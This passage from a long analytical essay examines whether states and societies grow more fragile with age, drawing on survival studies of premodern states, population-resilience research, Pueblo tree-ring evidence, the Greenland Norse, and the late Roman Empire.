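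Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* contrasts this with human ageing. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. The risk for states stops rising, which lets a few last far longer than the rest. The article reports this pattern in Europe, the early Americas and China. In *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), published in Wageningen University's magazine *Resource*, Marten Scheffer adds that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival.

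The evidence that states age is that their risk of ending rises as they get older, and that rise depends mostly on how many states ended young. An average life of 200 years is not evidence of ageing, because a constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year would produce the same average. Under that constant risk, 37 per cent of states would outlive the average and 14 per cent would last at least twice as long. Headlines about a "shelf life" or a 200-year average are therefore misleading.

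If the rise in hazard is real, at least some states must have become more likely to end as they aged. A mixture of sturdy and fragile states, each with a constant hazard, can only produce a flat or falling hazard for the group. The levelling off is harder to interpret. States may stop weakening after two centuries, or each may keep weakening while the frailest drop out, which holds the average hazard steady.

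Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states might weaken because of environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, or institutions that enrich a few at the expense of the rest. Their survival curves can't show which of these causes is responsible. The team also points to critical slowing down, the increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances that can come before a tipping point. Researchers have reported it among Europe's first farmers and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, but Scheffer acknowledges that this evidence is inconclusive and that most premodern states left no suitable data.

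### How Kemp built the dataset

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how Kemp and Oscar Rousham assembled the dates. They merged Taagepera's surveys of empires, the Seshat databank, a four-volume encyclopedia of empire and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states since 1815. They then removed duplicates and added 22 entries, mostly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms, from a wider search. The full dataset has more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021. Scheffer's team stopped at 1800 because many later states still exist and because the team thought modern states behave differently.

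Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and take resources from them by coercion. To qualify, a polity needed a formal apparatus for making rules, authority that did not rest on a ruler's charisma, and continuous control of more than one city. He also considered how far experts agreed. The dates come from common scholarly opinion, and Kemp concedes that experts seldom say what they mean by the beginning or end of a state.

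The Seshat check was not fully independent. Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS, so an error in Seshat's dates could appear in both samples.

The endings also vary widely in kind. In MOROS, the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another counts as an ending, even if a coup or a warlord only changed the ruling family, although Kemp marks these dynastic shifts so that researchers can separate them. A fundamental change of political form, such as Rome's change from Republic to Empire, also counts. But the Roman state of the first century BC kept its capital and provinces and continued to collect taxes, so in this report's terms the change was a transformation, and arguably an adaptation. Tim Lenton, who worked on the study with Kemp, says in the Washington State University account that long-lived societies "had to reinvent themselves in the process". If a historian records each reinvention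 as the end of one state and the start of another, a society that adapts well will look like a series of short-lived failures.

Other researchers made different choices about where one empire ends and another begins. Arbesman's list has Rome and Byzantium as separate empires, lasting 400 and 350 years. Ciliberti's database joins them into one empire that lasted more than a thousand years, but splits China by dynasty. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasts a thousand years in Arbesman's list and about two thousand in Ciliberti's database.

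MOROS omits Elam, one of 30 polities that Kemp excluded because their statehood was doubtful or their dates were disputed or uncertain by decades. The Maya, the Papal States and Venice were also excluded. Elam and Venice are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's database, so the exclusions probably removed some very durable polities and made old states look more fragile than they were. The effect on the first two centuries should be small, however. If all 30 had outlived their second century, putting them back among the 324 would lower the hazard of the youngest states by about 8 per cent and that of the older ones by somewhat more, so the rise in hazard with age would shrink only a little.

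### The states that ended too soon to count

Short-lived states missing from the record could matter much more. Suppose 1,000 states face a constant hazard of 0.4 per cent a year, so that 18.1 per cent of those still standing end in each half-century. Suppose also that historians have no record of half the states that ended before the age of 50, or of a quarter of those that ended between 50 and 100.

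| Age in years | States that really ended | Endings on record | Recorded states that reached this age | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 181 | 91 | 872 | 10.4% |
| 50 to 100 | 148 | 111 | 782 | 14.2% |
| 100 to 150 | 122 | 122 | 670 | 18.1% |
| 150 to 200 | 99 | 99 | 549 | 18.1% |

In the example, the apparent risk climbs for a century and then levels off, much as in the study by Scheffer and colleagues, even though no state becomes more fragile with age. For the climb to last two centuries, some states that ended in their second century would also have to be missing.

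Short-lived states may be underrepresented in MOROS. A state that lasted twenty years left fewer inscriptions, coins and chroniclers than one that lasted two hundred. Kemp's requirement that authority should not depend on a ruler's charisma is sensible for defining a state, but it will tend to exclude conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died. Ciliberti's database, which does include empires that lasted only a few years, shows no lower risk for young empires. This is only suggestive, because his database differs in other ways too, notably in its focus on empires and its inclusion of some from after 1800. A good test would be to add every known short-lived polity to MOROS, under a looser definition, and see whether risk still rises with age.

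We don't yet know whether young states were safer. But all four studies found that old states were no safer than middle-aged ones, and none found that risk falls with age. This evidence gives no reason to expect a state that has lasted three hundred years to survive its next crisis more easily than one that has lasted two hundred.

### Simulated states

Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, simulated farming states and steppe nomads in Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation offers one possible explanation of why a state might weaken over a couple of centuries. Each state has farmers and a smaller class of warriors. More land feeds more warriors, who can then conquer more land. Expansion stops when the state meets strong neighbours, poor land or the limit of its supply lines, but the number of warriors keeps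 growing. When it reaches 85 per cent of what a region can support, the warriors turn on one another and the state splits in two.

In this model, a state becomes more fragile with age even if it makes no mistakes, because its earlier success produces more claimants than it can reward. The population grows by 1.35 per cent a year when there is plenty of room, and more slowly as the land fills up. Warriors reach the 85 per cent threshold about 210 years after expansion stops if they occupy a quarter of their places at that point, or after about 130 years if they occupy half. Both figures ignore migration and deaths in battle.

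Besides the clock, rivals can also end a state in the simulation by annexing all its land piece by piece. Land that no state controls takes the fewest warriors to conquer, but as states split and spread, they eventually fill all the connected farmland. A state can then expand only by taking land from others. This suggests another explanation for what Scheffer and colleagues found. An old state might be in more danger because other states have filled the land around it, rather than because it has decayed internally.

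Bennett's simulation reproduces much of the historical pattern, but this does not show that its mechanism is right. An earlier version of his model accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in where large states were located over three thousand years. A rival model by Peter Turchin and colleagues, in which states grow as habits of cooperation spread under military pressure from the steppe, accounted for up to 65 per cent.

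The models also differ on sudden endings. Ciliberti measured an empire's size by counting the modern countries inside its borders. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half and stayed at that size until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank somewhat over the last fifth of their lives. Both kinds were still large when they fell. He fits the growth with an equation in which an empire expands by about 1.1 per cent a year until pressure from its neighbours stops it. Nothing in the equation makes a large empire collapse, so he attributes the end to rare outside events such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis.

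In the game-theoretic model of Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, the same kind of ending can come from within. Factions decide whether to accept the political order or rebel at some loss to themselves. A little discontent does no harm for a long time, but it can bring the state down suddenly once political inequality has built up far enough. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful and most able to wage foreign wars or spend lavishly. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test this against, so they checked how much the result changed with their assumptions. The model therefore shows what is possible, not what usually happened. Still, it implies that a large territory and a confident government are weak evidence of strength. Ciliberti's measure of size could not have detected this build-up of inequality.

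### Populations that fell and recovered

Studies of lifespans record only whether a state ended, so they cannot show whether repeated crises made anyone better at coping. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined this for prehistoric populations in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years.

The researchers used radiocarbon dates to track population. More people leave more charcoal, bone and seeds to date, so the number of dated remains from a period is a rough index of population. For each region, they fitted a curve of steady growth and looked for periods when the index fell significantly below it. They found 154 such downturns, with a median length of 98 years. In about a third of them, the index fell by more than half.

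They scored each downturn in two ways. Call the index b at the start, x at its lowest point and e at the end. Then

resistance = 1 − 2(b − x) ÷ (b + (b − x)),

recovery = 2(b − x) ÷ ((b − x) + |b − e|) − 1.

If the index falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90, resistance is 0.43 and recovery is 0.6. A population that doesn't fall at all scores 1 for resistance, and one that returns exactly to its starting level scores 1 for recovery. (The paper calls the second score "resilience", which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

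Riris and colleagues tested factors including the type of disturbance and how people used the land, but only the frequency of downturns was related strongly enough to both resistance and recovery to stay in the final models. Populations that had more frequent downturns tended to have shallower declines and recover better. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of the variation in recovery. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups, and the researchers conclude that food production may have made populations more vulnerable while also giving them more practice at coping. They speculate that hard times taught people about their landscape, strengthened the networks through which knowledge spread, and encouraged investment in infrastructure.

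This is the best systematic evidence that experience of crises helps, but its measure of downturn frequency raises a serious doubt. The published formula divides a downturn's running number (1 for the region's first, 5 for its fifth) by the length of that downturn. One would expect it to divide the number of downturns in a region by the years that the region's record covers. Under the published formula, a fifth downturn that lasted 50 years scores 100 per millennium, and one that lasted 500 years scores 10. The score therefore rises with experience, but also when a downturn is short. Short downturns are likely to be shallow, since the population has less time to fall. If so, some of the reported effect would appear even if nobody had learned anything from earlier crises. The data and scripts are public, so another team could repeat the analysis using, for example, the number of downturns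 in the previous thousand years.

The recovery score also has a smaller problem. Because the growth curve keeps rising, a population can stay below it and still be larger at the end of a "downturn" than at the start. If the index falls from 100 to 60 and ends at 150, its recovery score is −0.11, which is lower than the score for the population that ended at 90. Riris and colleagues noticed this in central China, Korea and the Caribbean, where 11 downturns had negative scores. They treat these as fast recoveries, but the scores in the statistical models remain low.

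The sample is also selective. The researchers excluded studies that reported no downturns, so a population that came through every drought without one is missing. Within the regions they kept, a shock that caused no significant fall in population doesn't count as a disturbance. They therefore measured how often populations fell, which is not quite the same as how often shocks hit them. They had no separate record of droughts, wars or epidemics to compare with the falls, and for 65 of the 154 downturns there is no clear evidence of any cause.

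Survivorship may also play a part, since the most fragile communities may have died out or moved away in the early downturns. The statistical models account for lasting differences between regions, but not for changes in who lived there. Riris and colleagues write of the resilience of "survivor populations".

### How both results can be true

The findings that states became more fragile with age and that populations gained from frequent crises are compatible because they concern different things. Scheffer and colleagues measured how long a state had existed, while Riris and colleagues measured how often a region's population had declined, regardless of whether or how it was governed.

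Suppose five states rule the same valley in turn, each for about two hundred years. Each becomes more likely to fall as it ages, and each fall brings famine and war. The first time, the population drops by half, because people have never had to manage without the state's granaries. By the fifth time, families keep their own stores and know which hillsides will bear crops in a dry year, and the population drops by only 20 percent. A survival analysis of the states would show that they become more fragile with age, while the population record would show people becoming more resilient with each collapse.

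This could happen because a state and its people accumulate different things. Farmers can keep their knowledge of soils, seeds and water when a government falls. A government's debts and its rewards to old supporters grow while it lasts, and may disappear with it. If that is right, the end of a state might help the population to recover, as Kemp believes it often did. This remains a conjecture, because neither study matched records of states with records of populations. Someone could test it by comparing the dates of states with radiocarbon curves for the same regions and checking whether populations fell less when a later state ended than when an earlier one did.

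The experience of the surrounding population is some help to a particular state, court or bank, which can recruit people who know how to cope. But a population can take a century to recover and still count as resilient, while a government may not survive a few years of being unable to collect taxes or pay its soldiers. Half of the downturns that Riris and colleagues studied lasted 98 years or more, and in 86 per cent of them the index had not regained its starting level by the end.

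## Why did Pueblo farmers and the Greenland Norse leave after centuries of coping?

The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest and the Norse farmers of Greenland both came through centuries of bad years, then disappeared from the land they had farmed, the Pueblo farmers by about 1280 and the Norse by about 1450. Radiocarbon dates can follow a population over centuries, but they are too coarse to show how a community behaved in its last decades. The Pueblo record is much finer because archaeologists can date the timber in the houses to the year. The Norse left no yearly record, but their bones, rubbish heaps and trade goods, along with a few written reports, show how they changed their way of life.

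### Eight centuries of Pueblo building

From about 500 to 1300, maize farmers lived around the Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. In 1927 archaeologists divided their history into periods by the style of their buildings and pottery and the layout of their settlements. Four of these periods, Basketmaker III and Pueblo I, II and III, fall within those eight centuries. In each period, construction flourished and then declined. Communities broke up, and people tried new locations, house types and pottery. The early breaks were transformations, in which the old village order ended but farmers stayed in the region and built another.

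Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, asked whether the villages had become fragile before each break. They used two yearly series, one of which is the number of trees that builders felled. Archaeologists have been collecting beams from these sites for a century, and where a beam's outermost ring survives, it gives the year the tree was cut.

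The other series is the share of the region where maize could grow on rain and snow alone. Researchers calculate it by dividing the Southwest into 691,200 cells of a little under one square kilometre, as Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*. A cell counts as suitable in a given year if it had more than 30 centimetres of precipitation and enough accumulated warmth. Both figures come from tree rings that are sensitive to rain and temperature.

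Nobody can measure what the villagers thought of their leaders, rituals and prospects. The researchers assumed that changes in how much people built partly reflected whether they felt safe and still had faith in the village. They admit that tree felling is not a straightforward measure of these attitudes.

### Why a fragile system recovers slowly

In Walker and colleagues' picture of a ball in a hollow, the ball takes longer to roll back after a push as the hollow gets shallower. This is called critical slowing down, and it can show up in data before the ball leaves the hollow.

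Suppose that a fraction r of this year's disturbance is still there next year, and that chance adds a new disturbance e every year:

x(t) = r · x(t − 1) + e(t).

After three years, less than 1 per cent of a disturbance is left if r is 0.2, but 73 per cent is left if r is 0.9. Nobody can observe r directly in an ancient village, but it affects two statistics that researchers can calculate from a yearly series. One is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each year's value and the previous year's, which equals r. The other is the variance, which equals the variance of e divided by (1 − r²). It is 1.04 times the variance of e when r is 0.2 and 5.3 times when r is 0.9, because more of each old disturbance remains when new ones arrive. Both statistics should rise as a system nears a tipping point. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, lists both signs in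 a shallow lake before it turned from clear to murky.

Scheffer and van Nes's team illustrated how this might work in a village with a simple model of opinion:

A(t) = tanh(P + c · A(t − 1) + σξ(t)).

A is the average attitude, which the function tanh keeps between −1 (everyone is content) and +1 (everyone wants change). P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with one's neighbours, and σξ stands for random events such as a bad harvest.

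In the model, if c is 2 and there are no random events, attitude settles at −0.96 when P is 0, and 17 per cent of a small disturbance remains after a year. When P rises to 0.5, attitude only moves to −0.80, but 71 per cent of a disturbance remains after a year. At a P of about 0.53, disturbances stop fading, contentment becomes unstable, and attitude jumps to +0.99. A survey shortly before the jump would have found most people still fairly content. The increasing time each bout of unrest took to die down would have been a better warning.

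Critical slowing down does not come before every kind of collapse. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links this warning sign to tipping in which conditions change gradually until the stable state disappears. It distinguishes this from tipping caused by a random push, which can move a system out of a stable state that still exists, and from tipping caused by conditions changing too fast for the system to keep up. A society could collapse in either of the last two ways without showing critical slowing down first.

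### What the felled trees showed

The researchers calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation of the tree counts over a 60-year window, which they moved forward one year at a time. They first removed the long-run trend from each period's counts, since a trend can distort both measures, and left out the collapses so that the results covered only the years before them.

Autocorrelation rose during Basketmaker III, Pueblo I, Pueblo II and early Pueblo III. To test how easily chance could produce this, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial series for each real one, with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations but scrambled timing. The combined P value for autocorrelation was 0.0038, so chance alone would produce rises this consistent about four times in a thousand. Variance also rose, but this P value covers only autocorrelation.

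Bad weather explains much less about why Pueblo farmers left than one might expect. Building tended to follow maize conditions over the current year and the previous five, but every period had sharp dips in those conditions that didn't cause a collapse. The Basketmaker III and Pueblo I periods both ended in poor years, but villagers had come through worse ones earlier. At the end of Pueblo II, building declined before the drought of the mid-1100s. These patterns fit the idea that a fragile society can collapse under a shock it would once have survived.

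Some independent evidence also suggests trouble. Violence increased towards the end of Pueblo I, II and III. In southwestern Colorado, differences in wealth peaked late in Pueblo I, late in Pueblo II and early in Pueblo III, and violence peaked after each. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that growing villages used up nearby resources and had to farm more distant fields, while people who had invested heavily in their houses and rituals put off leaving. They also considered a simpler explanation for the autocorrelation, that people simply repeated what they had done the year before. But habit would probably not have made the swings in building larger. In most periods, building also followed the climate more closely over time, whereas habit would probably have weakened that link.

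I have a doubt about the tree counts, because the researchers looked at phases when building was growing and archaeologists have dated only some of the wood. Suppose that building has a true autocorrelation of 0.5 throughout and varies around its trend by 30 per cent. With about five dated beams a year, chance survival adds enough noise to lower the measured autocorrelation to about 0.16. With fifty beams a year, it is 0.41. The variance of the counts would rise too. Growth in building could therefore produce some of both trends without any loss of resilience. Changing the smoothing and window length, as the researchers did, would not remove this effect. A better check would be to discard dates at random from the busy years until early and late years had similar numbers, and see whether the trends remain.

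The record also has no comparison group. Every phase of growth in it ended in a break, so the data can't show how often the signals rise without a break following.

### The departure of the late 1200s

Pueblo III ended differently. In 1217, during unusually bad years for maize, building fell sharply and stayed low for about a decade. The usual warning signals preceded this drop, and many migrants arrived around the same time. Conditions for maize then improved and autocorrelation fell, which would normally suggest that a society was becoming more resilient. But in the 1270s, during a severe climatic downturn, building collapsed for good. The whole remaining farming population left for the Rio Grande and other places to the south and southeast, and abandoned some centuries-old practices.

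The researchers conclude that this last departure must have had an external cause, because it lacked the internal warning signs of the earlier breaks. Besides climate, they mention possible pressure from foragers and the attraction of a new way of life in the northern Rio Grande.

Saying that the trouble must have come from outside seems too strong to me. The researchers warn that the erratic signals of late Pueblo III may be due to noisy data and a short period. Less than sixty years separate the drop in 1217 from the 1270s, so they had to use a 20-year window, and fewer than three separate windows fit into the period. A real loss of resilience could easily have gone undetected. The rise in violence towards the end of Pueblo III also suggests that some of the trouble came from within. One could even see 1217 and the 1270s as two stages of a single ending, since people had probably begun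 to leave the north in between, and the signals did rise before the first stage.

Slower pressures had been building for centuries. Kohler and colleagues estimate that the population grew fastest between about 500 and 1000 or 1100 and peaked sometime between 1200 and 1300. Tooth defects that indicate childhood hunger or disease became about 25 per cent more common between roughly 800 and 1100. The climate began to get worse for growing maize in about 1200, when there were more farmers than ever before.

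Kohler's team also measured how much room people had to move. They compared how often farmers lived in cells suited to maize with how common such cells were across the Southwest. The gap is wide when farmers can choose good land and narrows as they have to settle for worse. It narrowed over time, and the team argues that families found it increasingly hard to leave their villages. Open land was probably one of the main things that helped people recover from the earlier breaks, because they could spread out and start again nearby. By the 1270s there was much less of it, and people who wanted to start again had to leave the region.

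The climate of the 1270s probably triggered the departure, but by then people had fewer places left to go. The village order of the Four Corners failed, but the move seems to have worked, since Pueblo societies continued along the Rio Grande.

### How the Norse fed themselves in Greenland

Around 985, settlers from Iceland founded two groups of farms on the southwest coast of Greenland. The Eastern Settlement, near the island's southern tip, grew to about 500 farms. The smaller Western Settlement lay about 385 kilometres to the northwest. Estimates of the colony's peak population range from about 1,400 to 3,000. The settlers shared institutions that held the colony together: laws, parish churches, communal hunts, and large farms that helped smaller ones through bad years.

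Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues (2012) argue in *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* that the Norse adapted to Greenland, rejecting older accounts in which they stubbornly herded cattle until the cold killed them. In Iceland the Norse ate a great deal of cod, but in Greenland they switched to seals almost at once. Sea ice made winter fishing difficult, while harp and hooded seals came along the coast every spring, just as the winter stores were running out. The settlers also built lines of stone cairns for driving caribou, and they irrigated and manured their hayfields. Pigs disappeared from small and medium-sized farms, and many poorer farmers came to rely mainly on goats.

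The Greenland Norse needed migrating seals for food. In a computer model of Norse farming that Dugmore's team describes, herds alone could not feed a household under any realistic assumptions. A farmer who slaughtered most of the animals to get through a cold spell would have needed three to five years to rebuild the herd, with no grain or dried fish to fall back on. Hunting more caribou or local harbour seals risked wiping them out, but the migrating seals were practically unlimited. The spring seal hunt probably took most of the colony's boats and able crew, who drove the animals together and clubbed them.

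The climate cooled from the middle of the thirteenth century, after several volcanic eruptions, including a huge one in 1257. Winters got longer, sea ice increased and hay became scarcer. The Norse adapted by hunting more seals, while keeping their farms, churches and laws. Chemical analysis of their skeletons shows that food from the sea rose from about 40 per cent of their diet in the early period to about 80 per cent at the end. Seal bones became more common in their rubbish heaps over the same period. Dugmore's team believes that the hunt was critical in getting the colony through the cold shocks of the mid-thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries.

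### Ivory and the ships it brought

The Greenland Norse relied on seals for food and on walrus ivory to pay for imports. They had no iron of their own and no trees big enough to build ocean-going ships, so they depended on ships from Europe, which came mainly for the ivory. In 1327 they paid a church tax, largely in ivory, that was worth more than the yearly tax from about 4,000 Icelandic farms.

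Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic*, traced where the ivory came from. They compared DNA from 31 traded pieces of walrus, mostly skull fragments thrown away by European workshops, with DNA from 100 walruses of known origin. Before about 1120, most of the pieces came from herds near Iceland or the Greenland settlements. Fourteen of the later pieces came from the North Water, an area of open sea between northwest Greenland and Canada.

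Only the largest Norse ships could have made that journey. The researchers used sea trials of traditional boats to estimate that it took about 30 days to get there and 15 to get back, with two to four weeks of hunting in between. A crew that came home late missed the hay harvest, and one caught in the ice had to winter in the far north. The Norse may also have traded for some of the ivory with the Thule Inuit, who were spreading into Greenland from the thirteenth century.

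Greenland's exports of walrus ivory peaked in about 1250. By then elephant ivory from Africa was beginning to compete with it, and European trade was moving from luxuries to bulk goods such as dried fish and cloth, which Greenland could not supply. The Black Death reached Norway, Greenland's main trading partner, in the mid-1300s and may have killed more than half of Norway's population. Regular shipping from Norway stopped after the 1370s. The Western Settlement had failed by 1400. The last written record of the Eastern Settlement is of a wedding there in 1408, and archaeologists think the settlement was empty by about 1450.

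### Did the seal hunt become a trap?

Dugmore and colleagues argue that the changes that saved the colony in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries made it vulnerable in the fifteenth. Sealing had been one source of food among several. Once it supplied most of the food, the colony depended on many people going to sea in small boats every spring, far from their farms, in waters that were getting stormier. One bad accident could kill a large share of the hunters. An Icelandic chronicle records that in 1379 *Skrælings*, the Norse word for the Inuit and other native peoples, killed 18 Greenlanders and carried off two boys. If this is accurate, the colony may have lost up to 5 per cent of its active hunters in a single raid.

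The Inuit also caught ringed seals through the winter ice, using complex equipment and skills that take years to learn. The Norse never took this up, although it would have fed them in winter without interfering with their other work. Dugmore's team suggests that the solidarity behind the communal hunt made people less willing to learn from outsiders, especially heathen and dangerous ones. They call the result a "rigidity trap". Air & Space Magazine's *Why Did Greenland's Vikings Vanish?* quotes Jared Diamond's earlier claim that the Norse were undone by "the same social glue" that had helped them master Greenland's difficulties, though Diamond thought they had adapted badly.

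Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues (2018), in *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*, also believe the Norse were locked in, but they blame farming. (Dugmore and McGovern co-wrote this paper too.) In their view, the Norse made one small adjustment after another to keep living as European farmers. From the thirteenth century they gave up outlying farms and gathered along the inner fjords, where the hay was better, but this took them further from the seals they increasingly ate. Manure, which makes fields more fertile in a mild climate, also made Greenland's soil hold more water, so more ice built up in winter and the ground thawed later in spring.

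The two accounts are only partly compatible. Dugmore's team argues that the Norse changed their food supply so successfully that they came to depend on one hunt, while Jackson's team argues that they did not change enough. Strong evidence shows that the Norse diet shifted, but there is little evidence that the hunt ever failed. We have no record of a disastrous sealing accident, and archaeologists have found no physical traces of fighting with the Inuit.

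Ivory seems a clearer case of overdependence. When the market declined, the Norse had nothing else to sell that would bring the ships. But they had relied on luxury exports from the beginning, so this weakness did not come from adapting to the cold. Iceland had similar farms and laws and survived epidemics, famines, sea ice and volcanic eruptions, but it had 10 to 15 times as many people and could sell fish and wool. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, which models how communities lose skills, suggests that Norse Greenland may have been too small to keep up its specialised way of life once it lost contact with other Norse populations.

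### Drought and rising water

Raymond Bradley, Boyang Zhao and colleagues think the main climatic problem was dryness rather than cold. UMass Amherst's *Rewriting the History Books* explains that earlier temperature estimates came from an ice core more than 1,000 kilometres north of the farms and 2,000 metres higher. Bradley's team instead used mud from the bed of a lake beside a Norse farm in the Eastern Settlement. Fats from bacteria in the mud indicate past temperatures, and wax from plant leaves shows how much water the plants were losing. The temperature hardly changed while the Norse were there, but the land became steadily drier. Drier land grew less grass for winter fodder, and even in good years some cattle were so weak by spring that farmers had to carry them out to pasture.

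According to Live Science's *Drought helped push the Vikings out of Greenland, new study finds*, the drying began in about 950, before the Norse arrived. They therefore farmed through more than four centuries of it, and the drought alone doesn't explain why it became too much in the fifteenth century. Other researchers told Live Science they were surprised that the study found no cooling, since other records from Greenland do show it. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson pointed out that the study had not shown that the drought was bad enough to hurt the hay harvest much. He also sees no sign of a food shortage, and said that the Norse "still had plenty of food in the pantry".

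That last point also counts against the seal trap. Vésteinsson co-wrote Dugmore's paper, so even within that team the idea of a trap need not mean that people starved.

Rising seas are another possible cause. As Greenland's ice sheet grew, its weight pushed the land down and its gravity pulled the sea towards it, so the water rose along the coast even though the climate was cooling. *Did rising seas drive Vikings out of Greenland?* (Harvard Gazette, 2023) reports an estimate by Marisa Borreggine's team that the sea rose by up to 3.3 metres while the Norse lived there, at two to six times the twentieth-century rate. Three quarters of Norse sites were within a kilometre of flooded land, but the farms themselves did not necessarily flood, and people who live along fjords are usually close to the shore. The Norse must have lost some of their best low-lying pasture. But the flooding was gradual,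 so it better explains why farming got harder than why the settlement ended when it did.

### Death or emigration

The most recent accounts disagree about what happened to the Greenland Norse. Frachetti, Di Cosmo and colleagues (2023) write in *The dahliagram* that it is "now widely believed" that the Norse gave up their farms and went back to Iceland to make a better living. They had good reason to go. Kevin Smith, another archaeologist who spoke to Live Science, noted that an epidemic between 1402 and 1404 killed as much as half of Iceland's population and left many farms empty, on land much better suited to Norse farming.

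The specialists Shea interviewed for *The Vikings who vanished* (2026) did not agree on what became of the Greenland Norse. Thomas McGovern, who has worked on the question for more than forty years, thinks they probably died out in Greenland, since well-informed people in Europe had no idea what had happened to them. Christian Madsen thinks young people probably left on any ship that would take them. Jette Arneborg said there are no clues about how anyone got away. Madsen also said the worst of the Little Ice Age came after the Norse had gone, and that they mainly faced a more unstable climate.

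A planned evacuation seems unlikely, because the Norse had few large ships and visits from Europe had become rare. But people could have left without any plan. If the colony had 1,500 people in 1380 and shrank by 2 per cent a year through departures and fewer births, it would have lost 30 people in the first year and had about 365 left by 1450. Most of those who left would have been young people, whom the colony needed for seal hunting and haymaking. The last farms could then have failed because they had too few workers, even if there were plenty of seals offshore.

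I find this explanation the most likely, though the evidence for it is indirect. It would explain why nobody has found signs of mass starvation or massacre. It would also make the loss of the ivory trade a major cause, since fewer ships meant fewer imports and fewer reasons to stay. It fits less well with the lack of any mention in European records, because several hundred Greenlanders arriving in Iceland over a few decades should have attracted some notice.

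### How the endings looked beforehand

Pueblo farmers had left the Four Corners by about 1280, yet the tree-ring statistics would have looked reassuring in 1260. Autocorrelation had risen before each of the last four breaks, but this time it had fallen. Maize was also growing better than it had a generation earlier.

The people of Greenland's Eastern Settlement also had reasons for confidence around 1380, when, according to Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues, their population peaked after more than a century of cooling. They had doubled the share of their food that came from the sea, and they had kept their churches and farms going after the Western Settlement failed. If Dugmore's team is right, though, their most impressive adaptation, the move to seals, left the colony with little to fall back on.

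## Why did the western Roman Empire and the Qing dynasty fall after recovering from earlier crises?

Unlike the Pueblo villages and the Norse farms, the western Roman Empire and Qing China had treasuries and standing armies, so historians can often tell what each state used to get through a crisis and what it had left afterwards. The Roman Empire nearly broke up in the third century, recovered, and lost its western half in the fifth. The Qing dynasty survived one of the deadliest wars in history in the 1850s and 1860s, then fell within four months of a mutiny in a single city in 1911.

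### Fifty years of crisis, and the repairs

Between 235 and 284, generals fought one another for the Roman throne so often that historians don't know exactly how many men claimed it. A disease now called the Plague of Cyprian broke out around 249. In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian, and a commander named Postumus set up a separate empire in Gaul that lasted until 274. In 270 Queen Zenobia of Palmyra, a trading city in the Syrian desert, seized most of the eastern provinces, including Egypt.

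A History & Policy essay on Rome's collapse (2006) traces much of this to Persia. From the 230s the new Sassanian dynasty turned Iran and Iraq into a rival superpower, and Rome had to enlarge its army faster than it could find silver to pay the soldiers. The mints put less and less silver into each coin, and prices in silver coin soared. Landowners suffered less than one might expect, because they held their wealth in land, gold and purer silver. The Persian wars also kept emperors in the east, and their absence led many of the western usurpers to claim power.

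Emperors from Aurelian to Constantine repaired most of the damage. Aurelian (270–275) reconquered both breakaway states and gave up Dacia, an exposed province north of the Danube. Diocletian (284–305) appointed three co-rulers so that an emperor could be near each major frontier. He also split the provinces into smaller units and based taxes on new surveys of land and people. Constantine (306–337) issued a reliable gold coin, the solidus, and enlarged the mobile field army. To help pay for the larger army, the government took over town councils' funds. After these reforms, the empire kept nearly all its territory for another century.

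Archaeology suggests that the recovery was real. Since the 1970s, survey teams have counted rural settlements by collecting the pottery that deep ploughing brings to the surface, much of which they can date to within ten or twenty years. The number of settlements peaked in the fourth century across most of the empire, though not in northern Britain and parts of north-eastern Gaul. A densely settled countryside could still have been poor, but these surveys rule out the older view that the economy had collapsed before the invasions.

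The repairs also left the empire with few reserves. Persia remained a threat, so the troops and taxes raised against it couldn't easily be used elsewhere. The government had already taken the towns' money, and farmers had few ways to grow more. According to History & Policy, when a new crisis came after 400, the state could not raise its revenue much above the fourth-century level.

### How the west lost its provinces

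In 376, Goths fleeing the Huns, nomads from the steppe, crossed the Danube into the eastern half of the empire. Two years later they destroyed an eastern army at Adrianople and killed the emperor Valens. His successor, Theodosius, made peace with the Goths, then fought two civil wars against western rivals. He won the second in 394 by destroying the western field army at the river Frigidus. He died a few months later, leaving the east to his son Arcadius and the west to his ten-year-old son Honorius.

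At the end of 405 or 406 (historians disagree about the year), Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine and plundered Gaul before moving on to Spain. At about the same time, a revolt broke out in Britain and spread to Gaul and Spain. The Gothic leader Alaric, who wanted a senior Roman command but could never keep one for long, sacked Rome in 410.

Then the west seemed to recover. By 416 Honorius's general Constantius had defeated the usurpers, subdued the Goths and sent them to fight the Vandals and Alans. Halsall (2017), in *Barbarian Migrations and the birth of medieval Europe*, notes that the Christian historian Orosius, writing in 417, believed Rome had overcome this crisis as it had all the earlier ones. Centuries of recoveries supported his belief, and events remained consistent with it for about four years.

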